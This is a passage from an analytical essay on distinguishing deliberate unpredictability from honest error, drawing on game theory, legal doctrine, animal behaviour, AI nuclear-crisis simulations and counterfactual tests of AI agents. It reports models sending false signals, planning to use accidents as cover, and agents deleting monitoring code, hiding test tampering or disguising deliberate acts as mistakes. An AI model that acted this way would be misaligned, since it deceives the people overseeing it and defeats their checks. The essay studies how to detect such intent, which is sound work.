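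Finally, an observer may be able to look inside the agent. One program for Alice could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Another could estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Anyone who read the code would know which Alice was playing for money, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really measures it. Neither neural networks nor people have labelled variables like this to read. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that tests of behaviour and tests of a system's internals both assume that researchers can list the possible goals and define them precisely enough to look for.

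### The reply that observers never start from nothing

People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so these results may seem too strong. For example, people who see a driver swerve into a ditch usually assume he did not mean to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can make such judgements. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observing behaviour alone.

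That narrows the result but does not remove it. Agreement between observers is weak evidence if they all rely on the same assumption, and assumptions that work for neighbours may fail for a language model or a foreign government. Such assumptions vary even among people. The two researchers cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

The argument doesn't rule out finding laws in physics, where simplicity has similar trouble dividing a description of the universe into laws and starting conditions. Physicists can repeat an experiment with different starting conditions, and a falling stone doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, as an agent might if it recognises the test.

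When the stakes are high, observers can at least state their assumptions, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) does. The paper searches public reports for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own. If a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, it may have a conflicting goal, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The researchers told the AI model that classified the reports to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This default is reasonable while such errors are common, but it partly determines how many incidents they find. They expect ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. A capable agent that knew about the default could also exploit it by making deliberate acts look like mistakes.

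## Signs an outside observer can test

Deliberately unpredictable agents and miscalibrated ones tend to behave differently, if an observer can assume that the agent wants roughly what others in its position want and responds to incentives. Six of these differences are visible without access to the agent's records or inner workings. But a deliberately unpredictable agent can imitate a miscalibrated one, so it matters how much it would have to give up to do so.

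### Whether higher stakes change the behaviour

A footballer has more to lose from a bad penalty in a World Cup final than in a friendly. If he sometimes picks the worse side by mistake, he should do so less often in the final, since errors in the quantal response model become rarer as the loss from them grows. If he is deliberately randomizing, he should still shoot to his weaker side 38.5% of the time in the final, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the equilibrium.

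Raising the reward for only one action is a stricter test. In the Top-and-Bottom game, Row should play Top half the time whatever Row's prize for the Top-Left outcome, because only Column's payoffs determine Row's mix. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 25 pairs of students play each of three versions once, for money.

| Row's prize | Row plays Top: equilibrium | Row plays Top: students | Column plays Left: equilibrium | Column plays Left: students |
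|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The prediction for Row held only when the payoffs were symmetric. Practice doesn't remove the deviation from the prediction. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a game like the $3.20 version, in which Row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

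Most students in Row's position, though, picked the action that paid better against the opponents they actually had. Against opponents who chose Left 16% of the time, Top earned 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6. In the 44-cent version, Bottom earned 48 cents and Top 43.2. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that quantal response combined with a dislike of risk explains the choices in a variety of such games very well.

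So an observer can't conclude that an agent is blundering just because its mix shifts with its own payoffs. A steady mix doesn't prove that the unpredictability is deliberate either, because a fault like Deep Blue's timing bug would also be unaffected by the stakes. The rival's payoffs make a better test. Column's own payoffs were the same in all three versions of the game, yet Column players went from 48% Left to 16% to 80% as Row's prize changed. There is no reason to expect a simple malfunction to vary with a rival's incentives. But the pattern shows only that an agent is taking its rival into account, which it might do without randomising.

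Having more to lose also discourages deliberate acts. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, the second player could punish the first for making a selfish choice, but only by giving up some money. When punishment cost 40 cents, 88% of first players made the selfish choice and went unpunished. When it cost 2 cents, about a third of the pairs ended in punishment, which may have been spite. So an act that disappears when the agent has more to lose by it could have been either a slip or deliberate spite.

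A deliberately unpredictable agent can imitate ordinary error by behaving carefully whenever the stakes are high, but it then gives up surprise when surprise would be most useful.

### Who is watching

Feigned madness works only on people who see it or hear about it, so a pretender is likely to calm down in private. An agent with something to hide is more likely to misbehave when it thinks nobody is looking. Honest errors should be about as common whether or not anyone is watching, except that some people make more mistakes when they are nervous about being watched.

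An outsider rarely sees what the agent does in private. Historians can compare Nixon's performance for the Soviet ambassador with his chief of staff's diary, but the ambassador saw only the performance. Leaks, defectors and records that surface years later may reveal the private behavior, but usually too late to help during the crisis.

Variability can depend on the audience. A male zebra finch, for example, sings a more uniform song to a nearby female than he sings alone. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* cites experiments in which disabling a brain region called LMAN removed this difference. Females can tell the two kinds of song apart. They called less after hearing the uniform version in six of seven comparisons in *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*.

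The bird can evidently do better than the looser song, but he sings it when no female is there to hear it, so he can hardly be trying to confuse her. If an agent's variability changes with its audience, that is good evidence that the variability is under some kind of control, but much weaker evidence of its purpose.

To fake this sign, an agent that is pretending to be erratic must also act erratically in private. Its staff and allies then have to put up with the behavior, and some may start to believe it is real.

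### Limits the agent never crosses

A strategist who wants to frighten a rival without starting a war will stay short of certain lines. Someone who has lost control will cross them sooner or later. Suppose a coastal battery fires 30 "stray" shells near a foreign ship and never hits it. If a truly stray shell had a 10% chance of hitting, 30 misses in a row would have a probability of

0.9³⁰ = 4.2%

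A crew that was missing on purpose would produce 30 misses in a row nearly every time. But if a stray shell had only a 1% chance of hitting, bad shooting would also produce 30 misses 74% of the time, so the record would be very weak evidence of intent. The observer therefore needs to know how likely an error was to cause a hit. Even if that chance were 10% per shell, ten misses would be weak evidence, since bad shooting would produce them 35% of the time.

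A limit can also come from how the agent is built. *Trade-offs between performance and variability in the escape responses of bluegill sunfish* (Hitchcock, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports about 600 filmed escapes in which the fish never used some angles for their first turn, and attributes this to the mechanics of pushing a body through water. Similarly, a drone may never leave its zone because its software stops it at the edge. That limit would be evidence of the manufacturer's caution, but it would give little evidence about why the drone flies erratically inside the zone.

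A strategist can look uncontrolled by crossing a line on purpose, but in this example it would have to hit the ship. An agent that can't control itself would find it much harder to pass as a strategist, because it can't reliably hold back.

### Which side the errors favour

Suppose a hotel makes ten billing mistakes and nine of them are in its own favour. If each mistake were equally likely to favour the hotel or the guest, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of them contain exactly nine mistakes in the hotel's favour and one contains ten, so the probability of nine or more is

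11 / 1,024 = 1.1%

Statisticians call this a sign test. An observer who would have been just as suspicious of nine mistakes in the guests' favour should double the figure, to 2.1%. The probability that the hotel is honest also depends on how common dishonest hotels are, so neither number is that probability.

Selective reporting can easily spoil the test, because guests complain about overcharges but tend to keep quiet about undercharges. If an overcharge is three times as likely to be reported as an undercharge, 75% of the known mistakes will be overcharges even if the hotel makes both equally often. In a sample of ten known mistakes, there is then a 24% chance that at least nine favour the hotel.

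Honest mistakes may also lean one way. If most of them happen because clerks forget to apply discounts, perhaps 80% will favour the hotel, and the probability of nine or more rises to 38%. A fairer comparison would be with the mistakes of similar hotels that nobody suspects. Even a significant difference from those hotels would rule out only neutral error, because a clerk who has misunderstood the discount rule will overcharge every time without meaning any harm.

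A dishonest hotel can disguise a pattern of overcharging by deliberately making some mistakes against itself. Two undercharges would turn nine overcharges in ten errors into nine in twelve, and if errors were equally likely to go either way, at least nine in twelve would be overcharges 7.3% of the time. If the undercharges are for coffee and the overcharges are for rooms, the disguise costs the hotel almost nothing. An observer could expose it by adding up the money as well as counting the mistakes.

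### Repeated accidents in court

Judges have long had to decide whether a person's repeated accidents were deliberate. In 1915 an English court heard the case of a man named Smith, who said that a woman he had supposedly married had died in her bath by accident. The prosecution showed that two other women had died in the same way after supposedly marrying him. According to *State v. Green* (2023), the appeal court held that this evidence could not be used to show bad character but could be used to help decide whether the death was "designed or accidental". American lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances.

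Utah's courts used to apply the doctrine of chances only if the other events were material to the case, similar to the charged event, independent of one another and frequent enough to be suspicious. Independence and frequency matter just as much outside court. Six copies of a program that fail in the same way may share one bug, and would then count as a single accident.

Rare coincidences do happen, so an investigator who meets a person with two unlikely accidents needs to know how many people would stage them. If one person in 10,000 has a certain accident over a decade, about one in 100 million will have two by chance, or three people in a country of 300 million. If three others would stage two such accidents, a person who has had two is as likely to have staged them as not.

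The doctrine has recently done badly in American courts. In *State v. Green*, six women accused a man of sexual assault, and he claimed that each had lied for reasons of her own. The trial judge let the jury hear all six accounts together because it seemed unlikely that six women had independently invented such similar stories. At the request of both sides, Utah's Supreme Court then abandoned the doctrine as confusing and too far removed from the written rules of evidence, but it upheld the judge's decision under those rules. Garland, a defence lawyer, objects in an article also titled *State v. Green* that the court never explained how the accounts could rebut a claim of lying without relying on the man's character.

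Maryland's Supreme Court set a clearer limit on evidence of past acts later that year in *Francois Browne v. State of Maryland*. A man was on trial over the death of his girlfriend's child, and the prosecution told the jury that he had earlier pleaded guilty to child abuse in the death of his own son. Medical experts for both sides agreed that someone had killed the girlfriend's child, so the dispute was over who had done it, not whether it was an accident. The court held that the earlier case could help show who did it only by suggesting that a man who had done such a thing once would do it again. It ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting.

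The Maryland ruling is also useful outside criminal law. A run of convenient accidents is evidence that somebody intended them, but it doesn't show who. With an autonomous agent, the intent may be the operator's or only the agent's.

### Patterns over time

A fault tends to persist until someone repairs it, as Deep Blue's timing bug did. Deliberate unpredictability should follow the agent's interests, increasing before a negotiating deadline and subsiding after a concession. But deadlines also bring tired staff and hurried decisions, which cause real mistakes, so it helps to compare the agent's behavior before deadlines with its behavior in equally stressful periods when it had nothing to gain from being unpredictable.

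When an agent varies its actions all the time, the order of the actions matters more than how widely they are spread. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, make this point about animals that weave from side to side as they run. A wider weave has more variance, but a predator can predict it just as well. They measured unpredictability with entropy instead:

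H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible move and the sum runs over all of them. With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between left and right has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90:10 split has 0.47. An animal that strictly alternates between left and right also scores 1 bit if the observer looks only at the totals. Once the observer takes the previous move into account, the entropy falls to zero.

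A deliberately unpredictable agent can hide the link between its outbursts and deadlines by staging outbursts at random times. But it then takes the risks of an outburst when it has nothing to gain, and its threats become less effective because the target can no longer tell what would make the danger stop.

### What the agent does afterwards

A government whose pilot strayed over a border by mistake usually wants its neighbour to know it was a mistake, so it has reason to correct the fault, pay for any damage and let investigators in. If it sent the pilot on purpose, it would rather keep what it gained and hide how it gave the order.

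These responses differ in how hard they are to fake. An apology takes almost no effort, especially for a language model, which can write one as easily as any other text. Compensation is more convincing when it cancels the gain. If a trespasser gained 10 and gives back 10, it keeps only the benefit of any fear it caused or information it gathered. Correction is easy to promise, but the observer can watch whether the fault comes back. Access for investigators is probably the hardest to fake, since they might find the plan.

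Honest agents also sometimes refuse access. A company may fear a lawsuit, and an air force may not want foreigners studying its navigation equipment. IBM didn't give Kasparov the earlier games he asked for, but it had an ordinary competitive reason to withhold them, whether or not it was hiding anything else. Refusing access is therefore weaker evidence that an agent acted deliberately than granting full access is that it made an error.

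### Putting the signs together

In this table, faking means that a deliberate agent tries to look mistaken or out of control.

| Sign | Intent predicts | Error predicts | How to fake error | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | A mix that follows the rival's incentives | Fewer slips, unless the agent misjudges the odds or has a fault | Behave carefully when the stakes are high | No surprise when it is worth most |
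| Who is watching | Different conduct in public and in private | Similar conduct in both | Keep up the act in private | Disorder among staff and allies |
| Limits | Wildness that stops short of disaster | Occasional crossings, given enough chances | Cross a line on purpose | Real damage and retaliation |
| Direction | Errors that mostly help the agent | The same split as similar honest agents | Add errors that hurt the agent | Small, unless observers weigh the amounts |
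| Timing | Outbursts when there is something to gain | Faults that last until someone repairs them | Stage outbursts at random | Risk without reward, and a muddled threat |
| Aftermath | Gains kept and records closed | Correction, compensation and access | Apologise, pay or open the records | From almost nothing to exposure |

Suppose an observer gives odds of 1 to 4 that an agent's conduct is deliberate. Its errors mostly favour it, which is three times as likely under intent as under error. They also cluster before deadlines, which is twice as likely under intent. But the agent lets investigators in, which is only half as likely under intent. If the three signs are independent given the cause, the odds become

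1/4 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3/4

and the probability of intent is 43%.

The first two signs may well overlap. Suppose favourable errors appear in 60 of 100 deliberate cases and 20 of 100 erroneous ones, while clustering appears in 60 and 30. If the signs are independent within each group, both appear in 36 deliberate cases and 6 erroneous ones, a ratio of 6. But if every case with favourable errors also shows clustering, perhaps because the agent has more chances to gain before a deadline, both appear in 60 deliberate cases and 20 erroneous ones. The ratio is then only 3, the same as for favourable errors alone, so clustering adds no evidence and the probability of intent falls to 27%.

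Dependence between the signs can also strengthen the case for intent. If honest agents hardly ever show both signs together, so that the pair appears in 36 deliberate cases but only 3 erroneous ones, the ratio is 12 and the probability of intent is 60%. Among cases that already show the first sign, the observer has to estimate how much more likely the second is under intent than under error. For rare events such as military crises, there may be no such set of cases to count, so the estimate is a judgement.

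### Erratic escape in animals

Biologists face a similar problem when an animal flees in an unexpected direction. The animal may be making itself hard to catch, or its nerves and muscles may be unable to produce the same escape twice. Its variability can be useful even if the animal has no plan. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* argues that evolution can favour variability because competitors exploit predictable behaviour. Unlike someone watching a foreign government, biologists can also experiment on the animal.

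One way to tell deliberate unpredictability from miscalibration is to weaken the agent. A sick animal should escape more erratically if the variation is a failure of control, but less erratically if the variation takes effort. Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth (2023), in *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species*, injected 66 grasshoppers with dead bacteria, left another 66 untreated and chased each one up to ten times with a moving device. The injected grasshoppers varied their jump distance less, but the variability of their jump angles and of the distance at which they fled did not change.

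Winter and colleagues conclude that unpredictability may take resources to maintain for some traits and doesn't come only from error. But shorter jumps may be a simpler explanation for their result. The sick grasshoppers jumped 51 cm on average, compared with 64 cm for the healthy ones, which left less room for their jumps to vary. The researchers doubt that this accounts for the whole effect, but in their simpler analysis, variation relative to the average jump did not change. The experiment still counts against the idea that all the variability is clumsiness, since the sick grasshoppers did not become more erratic on any of the three measures.

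An observer can also test whether unpredictability protects the animal. In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022), predatory fish chased artificial prey that a robot moved from beneath the tank. The prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and at random angles for others. Both kinds of prey lasted equally long. The fish that couldn't anticipate the angle approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder, at least when the prey fled at a sharp angle towards them. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that variable escapes in nature may sometimes reflect the limits of an animal's body or senses.

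They also expect random escapes to work better against predators that can't change course after striking. *Dietary Escitalopram Reduces Movement Variability and Enhances Behavioral Predictability in Drosophila melanogaster* cites earlier work finding that spiders are less likely to catch fruit flies that vary their turns more. Moore and colleagues simulated attacks on desert rodents and found that jerboas, which run on two legs, took paths with higher entropy than jirds, which run on four, although the difference was borderline for one of the two jerboa species. The jerboas also spent more time in the open, which is less risky for animals that escape easily. But jerboas differ from jirds in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that erratic running keeps them safe.

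Some apparent randomness comes from how observers group their data, or from causes they haven't measured. Hitchcock and colleagues found that their sunfish most often used the first turns that gave them the most speed, so varying the turn meant losing speed. But different fish favoured different angles, and the pooled escapes were more varied than those of a typical individual. A predator that meets a new fish each time faces more variety than one fish produces. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* attributes several preferred directions to the time an animal needs to turn and the point where the predator's attack ends. An observer who didn't know those details might mistake a well-calculated choice for a random one.

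Researchers can also compare the same individual in two tasks. In *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions*, people changed direction about twice as much when escaping as when hunting, 19° against 9° per unit of time. The same people did both tasks, so poor motor skill doesn't explain the difference. But being chased may require more turns, even from someone who isn't trying to be unpredictable.

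The comparison suggested by the grasshopper experiment might also work for organisations. A government that varies its patrols on purpose needs staff to draw up and communicate each new plan, so the patrols should fall back into a routine when those staff are overstretched. If the variation comes from confusion, the same strain should make the patrols more erratic. An observer would need evidence other than the patrols to tell when staff were overstretched, and would have to allow for overstretched staff sending out fewer patrols altogether.

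## How AI models judged each other in simulated nuclear crises

A government facing an escalation can't read its rival's private reasoning and seldom finds out whether a supposed accident really was one, but a researcher who simulates a crisis between AI models can record both. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear powers against each other, and recorded their stated reasons, their forecasts and every accident. The models had to judge from a rival's record what its surprises meant, and they often got it wrong.

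### The crisis game

Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and more warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. Every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then declared a signal and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the signal.

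The players picked from 30 options described in words. Each option had a number that they couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Conventional war went up to 100, the first nuclear strike on a military target counted as 450, and a threat to destroy cities counted as 850. Whoever took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Twelve games also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won.

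Any action at 125 or above, where nuclear signalling began, could accidentally become one to three steps more escalatory. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. A player that rated the risk higher was therefore more likely to have an accident when taking the same action. Only the player whose action had changed learned of the accident.

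### How often they did what they said

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. The win counts in this table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Matched | Went further than the signal | Did less than the signal | Wins in 12 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 6 |
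| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 4 |

How often Claude's actions matched its signals varied with the level of violence. They matched in 84% of actions below level 200, but Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of actions between 200 and 500 and 60% of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

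His way of measuring the gaps could produce some of this pattern without any strategy. A player who announced artillery exchanges (60) and ordered all-out conventional war (100) counted as keeping its word, because the conventional options are close together. Most neighbouring nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step further usually counted as breaking it. Sorting the gaps by the action taken has a similar effect. Suppose a player always announces 250 and then picks 80, 250 or 575 at random. All of its actions above 500 will exceed the signal, and none of those below 200 will.

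The gaps between signals and actions may also include accidents. In one game, GPT signaled and chose 725, but an accident raised this to 1,000, and Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000. His percentages imply that the three models together went further than their signals about 105 times. If he counted accidents as actions throughout, accidents could explain up to 46 of those cases.

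### A strategy mistaken for bad judgement

Seven turns into a game it later lost badly, GPT attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signaled to "poor self-calibration". It thought Claude either failed to foresee how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. It didn't consider that Claude might be doing this deliberately. Payne thinks Claude was escalating on purpose and GPT was projecting its own restraint onto it.

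His main quotation from Claude doesn't quite establish this. Claude writes that it is going well beyond the action it expects from its opponent because its own position is catastrophic, which is a reason to escalate but doesn't explain why it announced something milder. Payne gives a better example in his article *Shall we play a game?* (2026), where Claude writes that its rival probably expects restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

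It is also unclear whom the false signals could have deceived. In describing the procedure, Payne says that players saw a rival's signal only on the next turn, but elsewhere he calls signals the only communication within a turn. If players did see them late, a false signal could affect only the sender's reputation, since it would arrive too late to mislead a rival about the action that went with it.

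GPT may also have been partly right. While playing against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn, so its escalation could have been both deliberate and miscalibrated. Another player, faced with a rival's mismatched signals, listed "deliberate deception or poor impulse control" as possible causes and decided to assume deception. GPT would have done better against Claude by assuming the same, but a player that always assumes deception will mistake every accident for a deliberate act.

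The models also misread restraint. Claude called GPT a systematic bluffer because GPT's actions kept falling short of its threats. GPT lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. In one of those wins, Claude was close to victory a turn before the end and read GPT's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT then threatened Claude's cities and won.

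GPT's change of behaviour is unlikely to be due to chance. It used nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the six without. If it were equally likely to use them in both kinds of game, a split that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different stories, some about national survival, so the deadline may not have been the cause.

Payne writes that GPT turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon, but acknowledges that it may not have intended to surprise Claude. A player that holds back while there is still time to recover, and takes risks when there isn't, would have surprised Claude in the same way without planning to.

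### Accidents that looked like choices

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The game prompted players to consider telling their rival that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Rivals mistook the accidents for aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT correctly noted that Claude's signals were unreliable but blamed a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

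His other example is weaker. After another of Claude's accidents, Gemini observed that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the probability of four or more accidents in five turns is

5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85 + 0.15⁵ = 0.2%

Gemini may have misjudged the latest escalation, but it was right that accidents couldn't explain the pattern.

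Someone who knew the accident rule could have ruled out accidents in other cases. Accidents only made actions more severe, only affected choices of 125 or higher, and added at most three steps. On turn 40 of one game, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) but ended up threatening cities (850), six steps higher. Even if an accident contributed, Claude must have chosen to go at least three steps beyond its signal.

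Several players planned to exploit their own accidents. GPT wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window, because Claude might now believe GPT would escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, expected its accident to make it look more reckless than it was and planned to use that impression to hold territory. Claude thought an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, but in another game it worried that an accident had exposed its reluctance to escalate.

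These plans resemble Nixon's attempt to seem barely under control, except that the player really had lost control for a turn. Like the government with the stray aircraft, the player let others think the error was deliberate. Payne doesn't show that any of the plans worked.

### Gemini's madman act

Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT. It called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". But Gemini won the fewest games, and its rivals rated its signals "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT. After Gemini used nuclear weapons, the other side de-escalated in one of nine cases, compared with one of twelve for Claude and two of seven for GPT. These are too few cases to rank the models.

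Gemini's actions went further than it had announced about as often as they fell short. Either deliberate variation or inconsistency could produce that record. Its forecasts suggest that miscalibration played some part. They missed the rival's action by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT. They also tended to predict more aggression than occurred, and a player that keeps expecting an attack may look mad because of that mistake.

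It is also unclear whether Gemini was hard to predict. Payne reports forecast errors for each model making forecasts, not for each model being forecast, so they don't show whether rivals found Gemini harder to predict than Claude.

The assigned roles also make these judgments harder to interpret. Beta's briefing described its leader as unpredictable, dramatic and "ultimately calculating", while Alpha's described him as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. When Gemini, as Beta, wrote of its "unpredictable bravado", it was using the language of its briefing. Payne's first quotation illustrating Gemini's use of the idea actually comes from Claude playing Beta. On turn 3 of another game, GPT judged Gemini to be erratic and probably poorly calibrated, citing its "leadership profile", which came from GPT's briefing and not from anything Gemini did.

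Payne answers that every model played both roles and kept its own style in each. GPT never called unpredictability a strategy, even as Beta, so the briefing can't be the whole explanation. But the match rates combine both roles, so they don't show how much of Gemini's inconsistency came from the role it was playing.

Gemini also made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. It did so on turn 4 of one scenario, acting on intelligence supplied by the game that the enemy was about to launch and that waiting meant "certain destruction". Claude doubted the same intelligence and began by pulling its forces back.

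### How far the records can be trusted

The models wrote their assessments and forecasts before choosing an action, and the game fed these back to them, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice. Payne also points out that Claude explained why it would threaten cities but not destroy them, and that it never went beyond the threat. But he also describes GPT diagnosing its own passivity precisely and then staying passive, so a stated reason can come before an action without causing it.

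The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT chose all-out nuclear war. Payne writes in the main text that it never did, and that accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000, but in four footnotes he writes that GPT "chose" it. A table lists comeback wins in 8 of the 21 games, while the text nearby gives twelve games, or 35%, but twelve isn't 35% of 21. Leftovers from an earlier draft could explain both discrepancies. Payne has put his code and full results online, so other researchers can check.

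He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings. He also expected newer versions to replace the models soon, and they have.

### The dispute over the accident rule

The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* has a sarcastic title, based on the fact that accidents caused two of the three all-out wars in the study. The post objects that accidents could only make matters worse, and that only nine steps separated the start of nuclear signalling from total war. Both of GPT's accidental wars ended the game at once, so GPT could not respond. The post also criticises Payne's charts for counting accidents as the models' own behaviour, and Payne for citing GPT's supposed willingness to wage total war as evidence that Claude's restraint was learned.

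The last complaint is well founded, even though Payne discloses the accidents elsewhere in the paper. GPT's two wars resulted from accidents, so they are not evidence that it would choose one. A rule that accidents can only escalate is defensible in an experiment about unintended escalation, but the results should then report players' choices separately from outcomes. The same problem may affect the finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a strike. Accidents don't account for what GPT chose in its two games, which was a campaign of several nuclear strikes in one and a final warning before a strategic attack in the other.

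### What the games can be evidence of

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames, which exist to study human judgement. They accept that such games reveal something about the models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, since published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Their criticism weakens Payne's claims to have tested theories of international relations more than it weakens his evidence on how models misread other models, although they add that it is hard to tell why a model acts as it does.

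League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes more from the rules of the game than from the training texts. In their own simulated border crisis, AI players set their own goals and found ways to avoid war, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson say they can't separate the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. Still, Payne's game rewarded the more escalatory side with territory, so some of what looks like a model's temperament may be a sensible response to the rules.

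Sudden escalation also occurs outside Payne's game. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had already found hard-to-predict escalation in all five of the older models they tested for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024).

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of how consistent models' choices are when they have no opponent. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. The eight included GPT-5.2, which Payne also tested, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer relatives of Payne's other two models. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged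 from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model were equally likely to give its usual answer on every prompt, it would reach that figure by giving that answer about 84% of the time. At least four of the five answers would then agree on roughly 83% of prompts. The actual share was 67%, so the models must have been consistent on some prompts and very inconsistent on others.

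A model advising on a single question gains nothing by being hard to predict, so this variation is unlikely to be strategic. Some of it may come from the order of the options, which Jensen and colleagues shuffled each time. If models vary this much without an opponent, inconsistency probably caused some of the surprises in Payne's games too, and a second run of the same game might have gone differently. Of the eight models, the new Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58% of answers) and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9%). This fits Payne's description of a related model as the most erratic player, though here the new Gemini had no reputation to build.

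Details that shouldn't matter to a strategist, such as the language of the prompt, can also change a model's choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a board game in which only their side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. Every model sees the same history up to the tenth round, and only the prompt's language differs. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. The payoffs were the same in both languages, so calculation alone can't account for the difference.

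## Changing an AI agent's situation to find out why it acted

In a counterfactual test, a developer returns an AI agent to its starting point, changes one sentence in its instructions or one file it can read, and runs it again. If the behaviour disappears, whatever the developer changed probably helped to cause it. Nobody can run a comparable test on Nixon's decision to send the bombers in October 1969, because that would mean replaying the month without the war in Vietnam.

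An AI agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so 100 runs can provide 100 independent observations, whereas a government and its rivals remember its last crisis. Many goals can still explain the same actions, but an observer can test them by changing what the agent knows or stands to gain between runs and keeping everything else the same.

Most experiments so far test whether an agent knowingly did something its user didn't want. An agent can do that without trying to be unpredictable, but the same method applies to deliberate unpredictability.

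### Reading the reasoning, then testing it

*Model Incrimination* (2026), by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, proposes a two-step protocol for investigating suspicious behaviour. Investigators first read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and list possible motives. The chain of thought may be misleading, but at this stage it only has to suggest ideas. Investigators then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if a particular motive is causing it. Since nobody knows the true motive, the researchers look for independent experiments that support the same explanation.

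In a later post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the team calls a harmful act misalignment if the AI system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that requires a user's approval for destructive commands may be enough. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

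The paper applies the protocol in six environments, including a type-checking task and a close variant of an arithmetic test. In a blog post, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz give full results for their arithmetic test and three other cases. The table shows one revealing change from each.

| Model and task | Suspicious behaviour | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 improves a funding email | Tells investors about the company's surveillance work | The product watches vehicles instead of people | 65% | 35% |
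| DeepSeek R1 reports on a maths test | Hides that somebody tampered with the test | A developer did the tampering, not an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% |
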